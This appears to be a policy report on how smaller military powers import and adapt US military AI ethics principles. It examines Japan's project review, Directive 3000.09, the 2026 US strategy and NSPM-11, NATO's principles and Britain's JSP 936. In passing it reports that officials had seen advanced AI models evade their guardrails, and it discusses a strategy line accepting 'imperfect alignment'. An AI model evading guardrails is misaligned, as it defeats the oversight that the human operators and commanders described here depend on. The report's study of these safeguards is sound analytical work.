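# How smaller military powers adopt and change great-power AI ethics doctrines

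## What it means for a military to import an ethics doctrine

Military AI ethics principles are non-binding statements in which a defence ministry or an alliance sets out how it will develop and use artificial intelligence. The best-known set comes from the US Department of Defense, which in 2020 committed itself to AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Other governments have since written their own principles, and some consulted the American text when doing so.

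A ministry can import such a text with little effort by translating and publishing the five American adjectives without giving anyone the job of applying them. Its minister can then give the same speech about responsible AI as a minister whose officials enforce the principles, even though nobody has the power to stop a weapon. Japan's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) cites the five adjectives and also sets up a Ministry of Defense review for any project in which AI affects a weapon's destructive function. Before work starts, reviewers who include legal experts check whether forces could use the planned weapon lawfully and whether it would operate with lethal force "completely without human involvement". The ministry cancels any project that fails the review.

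### Terms

In this report, a middle power is a state other than the United States, China or Russia whose armed forces or diplomacy have some influence. The report also covers smaller states, such as Singapore, where they write their own principles. Some definitions are narrower. *The Strategic Imperative of Inclusion* (Soliman, 2025), for example, names Türkiye, South Korea, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, states with advanced technology that keep an independent foreign policy among the great powers. This report includes Britain and France, although both have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council, because they import ideas about military AI. Both belong to NATO, which has common AI principles, and both endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States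 launched in 2023. They also export ideas, and Japanese officials summarised British and French policy alongside the American principles when they wrote their guideline.

In this report, "doctrine" means a power's whole published position on military AI, including its principles, weapons policy and diplomatic line. This is broader than the word's meaning in staff colleges, where it refers to the teaching on how forces fight. A state can adopt some parts of a doctrine without the others. For example, it can copy the wording of the American principles and still argue at the UN for a treaty that the United States does not want.

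An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action for a human to approve. Rules for autonomous weapons can fail to cover decision-support systems. An officer who spends a few seconds approving each target on a computer's list is not using an autonomous weapon, even if the officer gives each approval little thought.

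The US standard for autonomous weapons is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve each attack. Many supporters of a treaty on these weapons want "meaningful human control", a stricter standard whose exact requirements are still disputed.

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law of armed conflict. Under its rule of distinction, forces may attack only military objectives. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage, and precaution requires commanders to take steps to spare civilians. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a weapons review, in which a state that develops or acquires a new weapon determines whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Some states, including the United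 States, have not joined the Protocol. *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain* (Sweijs and Romansky, 2024) found that international initiatives on AI typically do not mention Article 36. The principles in these initiatives therefore tend to spread without the one procedure that could give them legal force inside a ministry.

### How principles reach other ministries

The text of a doctrine is the easiest part to import. The Japanese guideline reproduces the ten measures of the Political Declaration in a table, and its test for autonomous weapons calls for "an appropriate level of human judgment", which is nearly the American phrase. A military can also import the tools that go with the text. An appendix to the guideline matches the ministry's technical questions to a toolkit that the Pentagon published, most of it open-source software for tasks such as finding bias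 in a model or flagging data unlike the model's training data. An engineer who works through the toolkit adopts American ideas of what "reliable" means in practice, whatever the Japanese text says.

Alliances supply common standards. NATO, for example, published a summary of its AI strategy, with shared principles, in 2021. Shared principles do not determine how members apply them, and Sweijs and Romansky quote a prediction from earlier research that even like-minded allies would "derive their own interpretations" of the principles.

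Joint operations create a different pressure, which can lead a military to use more AI as easily as to use it more carefully. According to Adnkronos' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026), a ministry analysis credited AI target selection with speeding up American decisions in the fighting with Iran. An official warned that cooperation would be difficult if Japan's Self-Defense Forces could not keep up. The ministry wanted to use AI as much as possible while keeping humans involved. An ally in that position that adopts American practice takes on its speed as well as its safeguards.

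A military that uses shared or purchased software also adopts its developers' choices. When one state lends another an AI capability, the borrower is likely to want assurances that it meets the borrower's own ethical and legal standards, because the developers worked under a different legal system and culture. Sweijs and Romansky take this point from earlier work on defence ethics. A buyer has the same problem and may never see the training data or test results.

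Summits work through public endorsement. The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a non-binding Blueprint for Action, by Soliman's count. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, credit the summits and the Political Declaration with moving the debate beyond autonomous weapons and building momentum for General Assembly resolution 79/239 of December 2024, the first UN resolution on military AI as a whole.

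UN drafting is slower, but it can shape a ministry's internal rules. Talks on autonomous weapons have run since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus, and since 2017 in its Group of Governmental Experts. The group agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019 but not on a definition of the weapons. In December 2023 the General Assembly called for a report on these weapons, and the UN asked members for their views. The request obliged Japanese officials to write down a position, which Japan submitted as a working paper in May 2024. A year later, other officials at Japan's Ministry of Defense used that paper as the basis for the requirements engineers must meet in its project review.

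### Three accounts of what happens next

Three accounts of how rules spread, from political science and sociology, lead to different expectations about a defence ministry that adopts foreign principles.

The most cited account of how norms spread is Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and say it develops in three stages. First, "norm entrepreneurs" persuade some states to adopt it. After a tipping point, the norm cascades as other states adopt it because of pressure to conform, a desire for legitimacy and their leaders' desire for self-esteem. Finally, states internalise the norm and stop debating it. Their main example is women's suffrage, which twenty states adopted in the eight decades to 1930 and some 48 more adopted in the two decades after.

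Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of all states have signed up. Military AI is close to that threshold. By December 2024, 58 states had endorsed the Political Declaration, about 30 per cent of the UN's 193 members, and the 61 in Seoul make just under 32 per cent. But the comparison makes support for the principles look stronger than it is, because endorsing a non-binding text commits a state to far less than giving women the vote. Finnemore and Sikkink also require support from some "critical states", those without which the norm cannot achieve its purpose. For military AI these are the states that build and use the systems, just as they were the producers and users of land mines.

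Later scholars have questioned both the beginning and the end of this account. The political scientist Margarita Petrova studied the treaties against land mines and cluster munitions, which spread quickly although the United States, Russia and China opposed them. She argues that great-power opposition can help a norm take off, which would mean that middle powers write rules as well as import them. *Norm internalisation revisited* (2020) challenges the last stage, arguing that even a formally valid and widely recognised norm remains open to contest.

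Sweijs and Romansky apply the norm life cycle to military AI and place the field at an early stage. They compared thirteen international initiatives, seven of them military, and sorted their contents into seven themes, including compliance with international law and the exchange of good practice. They measured attention to each theme by its share of the words and its level of detail, a method they call rough. Then they asked how readily states would accept each norm, whether outsiders could verify compliance and whether anyone could enforce it.

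Their ratings suggest a trade-off between acceptance and verification. Compliance with international law and human responsibility score high on acceptance but poorly on verification and enforcement. Governability, the ability to take control of a system or switch it off, is easier to verify, but they expect states to accept it more slowly. Bias is a partial exception, since they think states are open to rules on it and that outsiders could one day check compliance. Verification is also hard because a drone with AI can look exactly like one without it, and its operators can change modes or load new software after an inspection.

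In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), Acharya objected that accounts of this kind treat the receiving side as pupils. He proposed localisation as an alternative, in which local actors reshape a foreign idea to fit what they already believe. They graft it on to an existing local rule and prune the parts that clash. Acharya expects localisation where local norms are strong, credible insiders argue for the import, and leaders think it will strengthen their institutions without replacing them.

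Acharya's evidence comes from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In the early 1990s its members took up a European idea of common security, recast it as "cooperative security", and built a wider regional forum around it. Later in the decade they considered a proposal to loosen their rule against interfering in one another's affairs. That rule was central to the group's identity, and the proposal produced only weak instruments. Applied to defence ministries, Acharya's argument implies that any changes to the wording of an imported doctrine will fit local law and institutions, and that the doctrine has become established when officials create new tasks or procedures for it. Here, "adaptation" means rewriting a text in this way, and "adoption" means taking it over with little change.

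In the third and least flattering account, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that many organisations adopt offices, programmes and policies because society regards them as proper, whether or not they help with the work. Doing so brings legitimacy and resources, but it also creates conflicts with daily work. Organisations handle these conflicts by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure while letting practice diverge from it. Goals become vague, as when hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them. Professionals work unsupervised, and data on results disappear. Meyer and Rowan add that such organisations try to minimise inspection, both by their own managers and by outsiders.

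Meyer and Rowan allow that the staff may be entirely sincere, and call the confidence they show "in no way fraudulent". Sweijs and Romansky describe a more calculating version among states, "norm signalling", in which a government professes a norm to improve its reputation or gain a seat at the table, but changes nothing.

Meyer and Rowan, who wrote about schools, hospitals and firms, expected closer control where outsiders can easily judge the output. Some of an army's failures are harder to hide than a school's. A missile that misses draws an inquiry, but nobody may ever notice that a model misidentifies one group of people more often than another. If Meyer and Rowan are right, decoupling should be most common for principles such as "equitable" and "traceable", and least common for "reliable".

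These accounts can all be true of the same country. A ministry might adopt a great power's ethical terms to be associated with respected militaries, adapt them to its own procurement rules, and leave the work of its targeting cells unchanged. Similar wording can't show whether a ministry is convinced by a doctrine or imitating it, because both would produce similar wording.

### Five questions, and a problem they leave

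Five questions, applied to each state in turn, separate wording from practice.

1. Is there a text? Without one, nobody can hold the ministry to anything.
2. Is there a responsible office? Someone has to apply the text, keep records and answer for failures.
3. Is there a review that can say no? Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend "checkpoints" that AI projects must pass, such as legal clearance or safety certification. It matters who sits on them. In Japan, as The Japan Times pointed out, ministry officials do the screening, and they depend on what companies choose to disclose.
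4. Is there a known case in which the doctrine changed something? This is the hardest to answer, because secrecy covers both the failures and the successes.
5. Does the state support binding rules abroad? A government that accepts a limit at home may still refuse to let others hold it to that limit.

A decoupled ministry can easily meet the first two. It can even meet the third on paper by approving everything it reviews, so the fourth matters most.

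Even a good score does not prove restraint, meaning a limit that stops, delays or changes a weapon or an attack that would otherwise have gone ahead. It is hard to show that an army would have acted differently without the limit. Every army wants weapons that work, so in principle it need not give up anything to promise reliable AI. Given its aims, the Japanese review may improve weapons without ever preventing one. It bars unlawful weapons and lethal weapons with no human involvement, but Japan had already renounced both. Its purposes also include making research more predictable for companies and promoting AI in defence equipment. When the minister announced the guideline at the ministry's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025), he linked the use of AI to new ways of warfare and a rapidly declining population.

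An empty list of cancelled projects is just as ambiguous. The review may be a formality, or engineers may know the rules and never propose projects that would fail. Finnemore and Sikkink partly address this problem by measuring a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The United States felt obliged to explain why it kept its land mines in Korea, and they treat that explanation as evidence of a norm against mines. Such explanations can show that officials feel some obligation to a principle. Showing that the principle restrained them requires evidence that a plan changed after review, or that a commander wanted to give an order and could not.

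## The United States: the most copied doctrine and its revision in 2026

Other governments borrow mainly from three American texts on military AI: the ethical principles of 2020, a directive on autonomous weapons first issued in 2012, and the Political Declaration of 2023. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued an AI strategy that mentions none of them, and in June the president ordered a rewrite of the directive. The Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

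### The five principles of 2020

Mark Esper, then Secretary of Defense, adopted the principles on 21 February 2020. They cover all of the department's AI, whether or not it is part of a weapon.

- Responsible: personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how the department develops, deploys and uses AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
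- Traceable: the staff concerned understand the technology well enough for their work, and can audit its methods, data sources and design documents.
- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service.
- Governable: engineers design systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or switch off if they misbehave.

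None of the five principles forbids a weapon or names an official who can reject one. They also vary in strictness. Engineers can show that a system has a working off switch, as "governable" requires, but "equitable" requires only that the department take steps against bias, whatever the result. The principles gained some force in 2023, when the Pentagon wrote them into its directive on autonomous weapons and told senior reviewers to check AI weapons against them.

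### Directive 3000.09, step by step

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The current text is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added the ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the rewrite for the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive did not prohibit any particular weapon.

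Officials first establish whether the directive applies to a system. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

Next they determine who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may find possible targets, rank them and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to strike. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that an operator fires at one tank column is semi-autonomous, while a drone sent to find and hit any tank of a given model is autonomous.

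Semi-autonomous weapons do not need senior review, and neither do some autonomous weapons. The exempt autonomous weapons include those that defend occupied bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, provided an operator can step in and stop the weapon. Supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations are exempt on the same condition. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, are also exempt. These exemptions apply only when the target is equipment, so an autonomous weapon meant to select people always needs senior review. Exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review, and the department must document why each one qualifies.

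All other autonomous weapons need approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. For the first approval, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. They check that commanders will be able to exercise appropriate judgment, that the weapon will stay within set limits of time and area, and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also look for a testing plan, a preliminary legal review and, for AI weapons, a plan to comply with the 2020 principles. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering, and the reviewers want results instead of plans. A weapon must go through both reviews again if its software, mission or targets change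 substantially.

Any of the three officials can therefore stop a weapon, at least on paper, but the deputy secretary can waive the whole procedure "in cases of urgent military need". Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, so a unit can try out a weapon before the second approval.

Little is known about how the reviews work in practice, although the procedure is the best known in the field. An article in Lawfare cites a Congressional Research Service finding that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through senior review. After the rewrite, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon, as DefenseScoop reported in *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely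 unforthcoming". The Pentagon has not disclosed any case in which reviewers refused a weapon or sent one back for changes.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" permits

Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use a weapon. The glossary defines "failure" and "fielding" but not "appropriate". In practice, the word lets reviewers accept different degrees of human involvement for different weapons.

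Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a stretch of coast for two hours and destroy any radar of a certain type, with nobody approving the individual strikes. Humans exercise judgment by choosing the place, time and target type, and by deciding to launch. If the drone cannot finish within those limits, it must break off or get further input from its operator. Reviewers could approve such a weapon under the directive if tests showed that it behaved as its operators intended. Japan's review, by comparison, rejects lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement.

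American officials sometimes describe a stricter rule than the one in the directive. In June 2026 a department official defended the policy to the Washington news site NOTUS by saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive does not use that phrase, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator". A foreign official who relied on the press statement would attribute to the Pentagon a rule it has never adopted.

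The directive also does little about decision-support systems. Because a person approves the targets, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous at most and does not need senior review, and software that is not part of a weapon system falls outside the directive altogether. Yet American forces have used AI most heavily for decision support. NOTUS relays reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude helped to organise a thousand attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Early in that war, American forces also hit a girls' school that their data, reportedly out of date, labelled as a military facility. NOTUS does not establish that AI caused the error, but a person approving targets from a computer's list would struggle to catch an error of this kind. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon should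 treat such targeting software as a weapon system in its own right.

### The Political Declaration

The State Department presented the Declaration in February 2023 at the first REAIM summit and issued a revised text that November, dropping a passage on keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Much of the Declaration restates the 2020 principles for an international audience. Endorsing states should minimise unintended bias, keep methods and data open to audit by defence personnel, give each system well-defined uses, test it throughout its life and be able to switch it off. Other measures, including legal reviews and oversight by senior officials of "high-consequence" applications such as weapons, resemble those in the directive. States should also train the people who use or approve AI to understand its limits and resist automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's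 output too readily.

An endorsing state promises to carry out the ten measures, declare its support in public, release "appropriate" information about what it has done, and keep discussing the subject with other states. The text has no deadline, reporting form, inspection or penalty. Each government decides what counts as senior oversight, so the text does not require a review like the one in Directive 3000.09. This helps explain how 58 states with very different armed forces and amounts of AI could endorse it by December 2024, though China and Russia did not.

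The Declaration's status in US policy is now unclear. Neither the January strategy nor the president's June memorandum mentions it, and neither withdraws American support. The United States also declined to endorse the text of the 2026 REAIM summit. The other endorsers made commitments that the United States, which sponsored the Declaration, has left out of its own AI strategy, although nothing in the Declaration makes those commitments depend on American conduct.

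### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, sent senior commanders and officials a six-page strategy for making the department an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). The department would begin with seven projects, including one to develop AI agents for battle management, from campaign planning to the strike itself, and another to test new ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled systems. Under the strategy, suppliers should deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release.

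Three passages concern restraint. Hegseth directed the department to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models free of supplier policies that might limit lawful military applications. He also ordered a "Barrier Removal Board" to meet monthly, with authority "to waive non-statutory requirements". Under the heading "Speed Wins", he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

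The last of these has drawn attention because AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system do what its makers and users intend. On that reading, Hegseth was telling commanders to accept some misbehaviour by AI in order to move faster. But the strategy does not define the word, which in a large bureaucracy can also mean agreement between offices.

The board may matter more, because it can waive "non-statutory requirements". Directive 3000.09 and the 2020 principles both appear to fit that description, since they are department policy that Congress has not made law. The strategy does not specify whether the board may waive a senior weapons review, which already has its own waiver procedure. The under secretary for research and engineering, who sets up the board, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. The same office is now responsible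 for both reviewing such weapons and removing obstacles to them, and the strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers".

Even the American legal review of weapons rests largely on department directives, because Article 36 does not bind the United States. The board cannot waive the law of war, but it might be able to waive some of the department's steps for checking that a weapon complies with it.

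The contract clause soon caused a dispute. Anthropic refused changes that would have removed its bans on using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February Hegseth ordered the company designated a "supply chain risk", and he quickly signed a deal with its competitor OpenAI, as Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) recounts. According to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), the label essentially bars a company from federal contracts, though many agencies were still using Claude while the case went through federal court. Anthropic's ban was stricter than Pentagon policy, which allows fully autonomous weapons after review. Hegseth held that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. The clause governs only American contracts, so an allied ministry buying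 the same models can still accept a supplier's limits or write its own.

### NSPM-11 and the missing update

President Trump signed a further memorandum on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the military and the intelligence agencies to speed up their use of AI, and replaces the Biden administration's memorandum on the same subject. It groups its policy under adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under "assurance", AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", comply with law and policy, and be tested. Agencies must also ensure that no company can switch off or alter a system American forces depend on, and must end contracts with firms that repeatedly act against the policy. Under "accountability", commanders remain responsible for respecting civil liberties and the law.

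The memorandum's terms overlap only partly with the five principles of 2020. It keeps "reliable" and leaves responsibility with commanders. "Controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, covers much of what "governable" did but omits the explicit ability to switch a system off. The memorandum has no equivalent of "traceable", which gave staff the means to audit a system's data and design. In place of "equitable", it forbids the government to "embed ideological bias" in AI. That ban does not address the unintended bias covered by the 2020 principle, such as a recognition model that works worse on one group of people. NSPM-11 does not revoke the five principles, and other countries may well go on citing them while American contractors work to a different list.

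The memorandum gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. In the week of the deadline, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* treated the update as still to come, and no new version was public by early December. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, but the latest public version is from 2023, so any changes since then are unknown to outsiders.

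Other plans have moved faster. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' drone efforts under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the officials in charge then scheduled the choice of a commander for January 2027 and initial operations for October 2027. They wrote that the secretary could delegate his existing authorities if Congress did not pass the legislation they wanted.

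The principles also appear not to have been formally withdrawn. Hegseth ordered the department's AI office to bring existing guidance into line with his strategy, which could mean rewriting the principles, but neither he nor the president revoked them by name in a public text. In October 2026 auditors working for Congress could still compare projects with the Pentagon's own responsible-AI guidelines. Officials told them that some weapons and other projects did not always follow the guidelines closely, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This gap between guidelines and practice is what Meyer and Rowan call decoupling, and it exists in the country whose wording other ministries copied.

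### Was restraint dropped?

Critics read the 2026 documents as a retreat. Human Rights Watch wrote that the January strategy "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. The strategy's public text does not remove the requirement, which still stands in Directive 3000.09, a document the strategy does not mention. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) more accurately noted that the strategy omits ethics without explicitly rescinding earlier policy, which could leave commanders to interpret or ignore the old standard as they see fit. However, the article mislabels that standard "meaningful human control". EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, focused on civil liberties. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that NSPM-11 pays only "lip service"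 to constitutional rights.

The administration responds that law, testing and command responsibility all remain. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents NSPM-11 as a way to give troops better AI while ensuring responsible use, and the official who spoke to NOTUS said that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for any AI tool. Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, partly agrees. He reads the June memorandum as more cautious than the administration's earlier orders, partly because it requires rigorous testing after officials had seen advanced models evade their guardrails.

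On the wording alone, the administration has the stronger argument about what is formally in force, but its case is weaker on how well the safeguards work. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds. Directive 3000.09 relies on that office to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The administration's appeal to law also leaves out the requirements that made the American doctrine worth copying, which went beyond the law, such as approval by senior officials at two stages and systems that staff can audit. The January strategy made those requirements easier to waive.

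The critics' case is also hard to prove, because nobody outside the Pentagon can show that the old rules ever stopped a weapon. The 2026 changes visibly removed some of the pressure to follow those rules. Horowitz, who has left government, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about a new directive because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He may be right, but even a perfectly reliable weapon can attack targets that a more cautious commander would have left alone. He did think Congress should write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

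The Senate Armed Services Committee had approved a bill of this kind on 10 June. It would put the review process into statute, so a board that can waive only non-statutory requirements could not waive it. The bill would also require that operators be able to intervene, that systems record how they selected targets, and that the Pentagon log failures and near misses. The committee also wants the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Liang described the bill's path through Congress as uncertain, and the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. A domestic law of this kind would not commit Washington to binding international rules, which it has resisted in Geneva.

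Allies have a practical interest in the outcome. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops by mistake. Gallego (2026) also warned that an incident could lead governments to restrict American access, bases or overflight, and that an adversary might tamper with a hastily fielded system to cause one. A government that hosts American forces may therefore have to decide, with only the 2023 directive as guidance, whether to allow such weapons on its territory.

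## NATO members: from alliance principles to national rules

In October 2021, twenty months after the Pentagon adopted its five principles, NATO's members agreed on six Principles of Responsible Use. According to NATO's published summary, officials developed them from "Allied approaches" and from work in international forums. Much of the wording came from the American approach. Members promise to use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", to give each application "explicit, well-defined use cases", and to be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon had used nearly the same phrases in 2020. Britain followed with five principles in June 2022.

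| United States, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | Britain, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| No separate principle | Lawfulness | No separate principle; legal duties apply alongside the five |
| Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility |
| Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Understanding |
| Reliable | Reliability | Reliability |
| Governable | Governability | No separate principle; human control comes under responsibility |
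| Equitable | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation |
| No equivalent | No equivalent | Human-centricity |

NATO's main addition is lawfulness. Members promise that their AI will comply with domestic and international law, including IHL and "human rights law, as applicable". The words "as applicable" let each government agree to the text without changing its view on whether human rights treaties apply outside its territory. The United States has long denied that the main UN treaty on civil and political rights binds it abroad, while the European Court of Human Rights has applied the European Convention to some acts of European forces abroad, including British troops in Iraq.

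NATO's lawfulness principle creates no new legal duty, since the law already bound members. The summary of NATO's AI strategy does not mention Article 36 weapons reviews, which could have given project teams a procedure to follow. NATO also loosened the Pentagon's requirement that staff be able to audit its systems. It asks for AI that is "appropriately understandable and transparent" and mentions reviews but not audits.

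### The review board and its unfinished standard

NATO made a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board responsible for putting the principles into practice. Each member nominates one person to the board, which cannot block a national project. Under its founding text, published by NATO, the board writes toolkits for the alliance's own bodies, whose project leaders periodically assess themselves against the six principles. Member states may use the same toolkits "on a voluntary basis". The board must also avoid raising "unnecessary barriers to adopting AI at the speed of relevance".

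Nikos Loutas, who heads NATO's data and AI policy, has described the board as a body that provides guidance and sets limits, according to the Philippine News Agency's *NATO's AI strategy focuses on responsible use*. That description may be fair for NATO's own projects, but the board's founding text gives it no such role over British or French weapons.

The board's main product was to be a certification standard. When the board began work in February 2023, NATO (2023) announced that the standard would turn the principles into concrete checks and be ready by the end of that year. Britain's defence ministry still described it as in development in November 2024, and no finished version appears to be public. NATO's own bodies will have to comply with the standard once it exists, but member states will not. It will be a process standard, so a certificate would show that developers followed the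 right steps, which is a weaker assurance than a finding that the system works.

NATO kept the six principles when it revised its strategy in July 2024. According to Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024), the alliance released only a summary with few details. In the summary, NATO promises assessment templates, review processes and a network of test centres that can judge whether an application is safe and consistent with the principles. It also wants members to take "measurable steps" to integrate AI into their forces, through commitments in the NATO Defence Planning Process, where the alliance sets capability targets for each member and checks progress towards them. NATO has no equivalent process for the principles, so it is more likely to question a member for adopting AI slowly than for adopting it carelessly.

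NATO offered the six principles as a baseline, noting that some members already had their own. For a government that has written nothing further, the baseline is its whole doctrine. Such a government can comply fully with the principles without appointing a responsible official or setting up a review with the power to stop AI projects, beyond any weapons review it must already conduct under Article 36. Its nominee to the board can be an academic with no post in the ministry. Members that wanted more, such as Britain, France and Canada, had to write their own rules.

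### Britain: named officers and risk approvals

Britain's principles first appeared in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). In November 2024 the ministry turned them into instructions for its staff with a directive, JSP 936, titled *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. Staff have to follow any instruction that uses "must", while "should" marks recommended practice.

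Human-centricity is the most unusual of the British principles. A project team must identify everyone whom an AI system affects, including "targets of military action", and assess the impact on each group. It must then show that the effects are as positive as possible and that the benefits outweigh any harm. A later paragraph treats harmful effects as "distinct from the intended military effects" of a weapon, so the team does not have to count the harm that the weapon is meant to do to its targets. The assessment could therefore lead a team to change a system that endangers people near a target, but it does not protect an enemy soldier from attack.

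The directive somewhat weakens the principle of understanding. In 2022 the ministry required that the relevant people appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs. The directive acknowledges that nobody may be able to explain how a machine-learning system reached a particular decision, and relies on testing instead: "What matters is the effectiveness and performance of these systems." That standard is reasonable for an engineer choosing between two models, but an investigator looking into a mistaken strike would learn little from a good average score.

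JSP 936 has a wider scope than the American directive on autonomous weapons. It applies to software that recognises objects in surveillance images, tools that propose courses of action, and language models in personnel offices. When an officer approves targets from a computer's list, the Pentagon does not require its senior review, but the British ministry must assess the software that produced the list.

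The assessment begins at the outset of a project, and the team repeats it whenever a material change alters the risks. The team rates each use of AI by the likelihood and impact of harm, and the rating determines who has to approve it:

- The service or agency running the project handles minor and moderate risks.
- Major risks go to a defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments.
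- The gravest go to the ministry's second permanent secretary, a senior civil servant, or exceptionally to ministers.

If a system presents unacceptable risks, for instance because it is already causing severe harm, staff must halt its development or use until they can manage those risks. On paper, Britain therefore has a review that can stop a system, and it covers much more than weapons.

Teams base the rating on residual risk, the risk left if the safeguards work as intended, so a team that is too confident in its safeguards can keep a dangerous project away from senior officials. The ministry also declined to list any forbidden systems. It accepts that some concepts may be impossible to build responsibly, but thinks it "much more likely" that developers could make a given concept acceptable.

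British policy is based on "meaningful human control". The ministry says that people exercise this control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which need not include approving each attack. Britain therefore uses the treaty supporters' term for a standard that allows about as much discretion as the American one.

Each major part of the UK Ministry of Defence must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and submit a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence. By October 2025, 17 organisations had named an officer, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). These officers set up procedures and training but do not test or certify systems, and the ministry describes their role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". An officer who signs the yearly statement therefore relies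 largely on other people's judgment of whether a system is safe.

The ministry said its progress was at a "formative stage" and that a shortage of qualified staff was the most significant challenge. Officials had expected this. The minutes of its outside ethics panel (UK Ministry of Defence, *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024*, 2024) include the reminder that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets must cover training and technical assurance. The 2025 report mentions no project that an officer or committee refused, delayed or changed. Britain answers the first three of the five questions better than most states, but on the fourth it has disclosed no more than the Pentagon.

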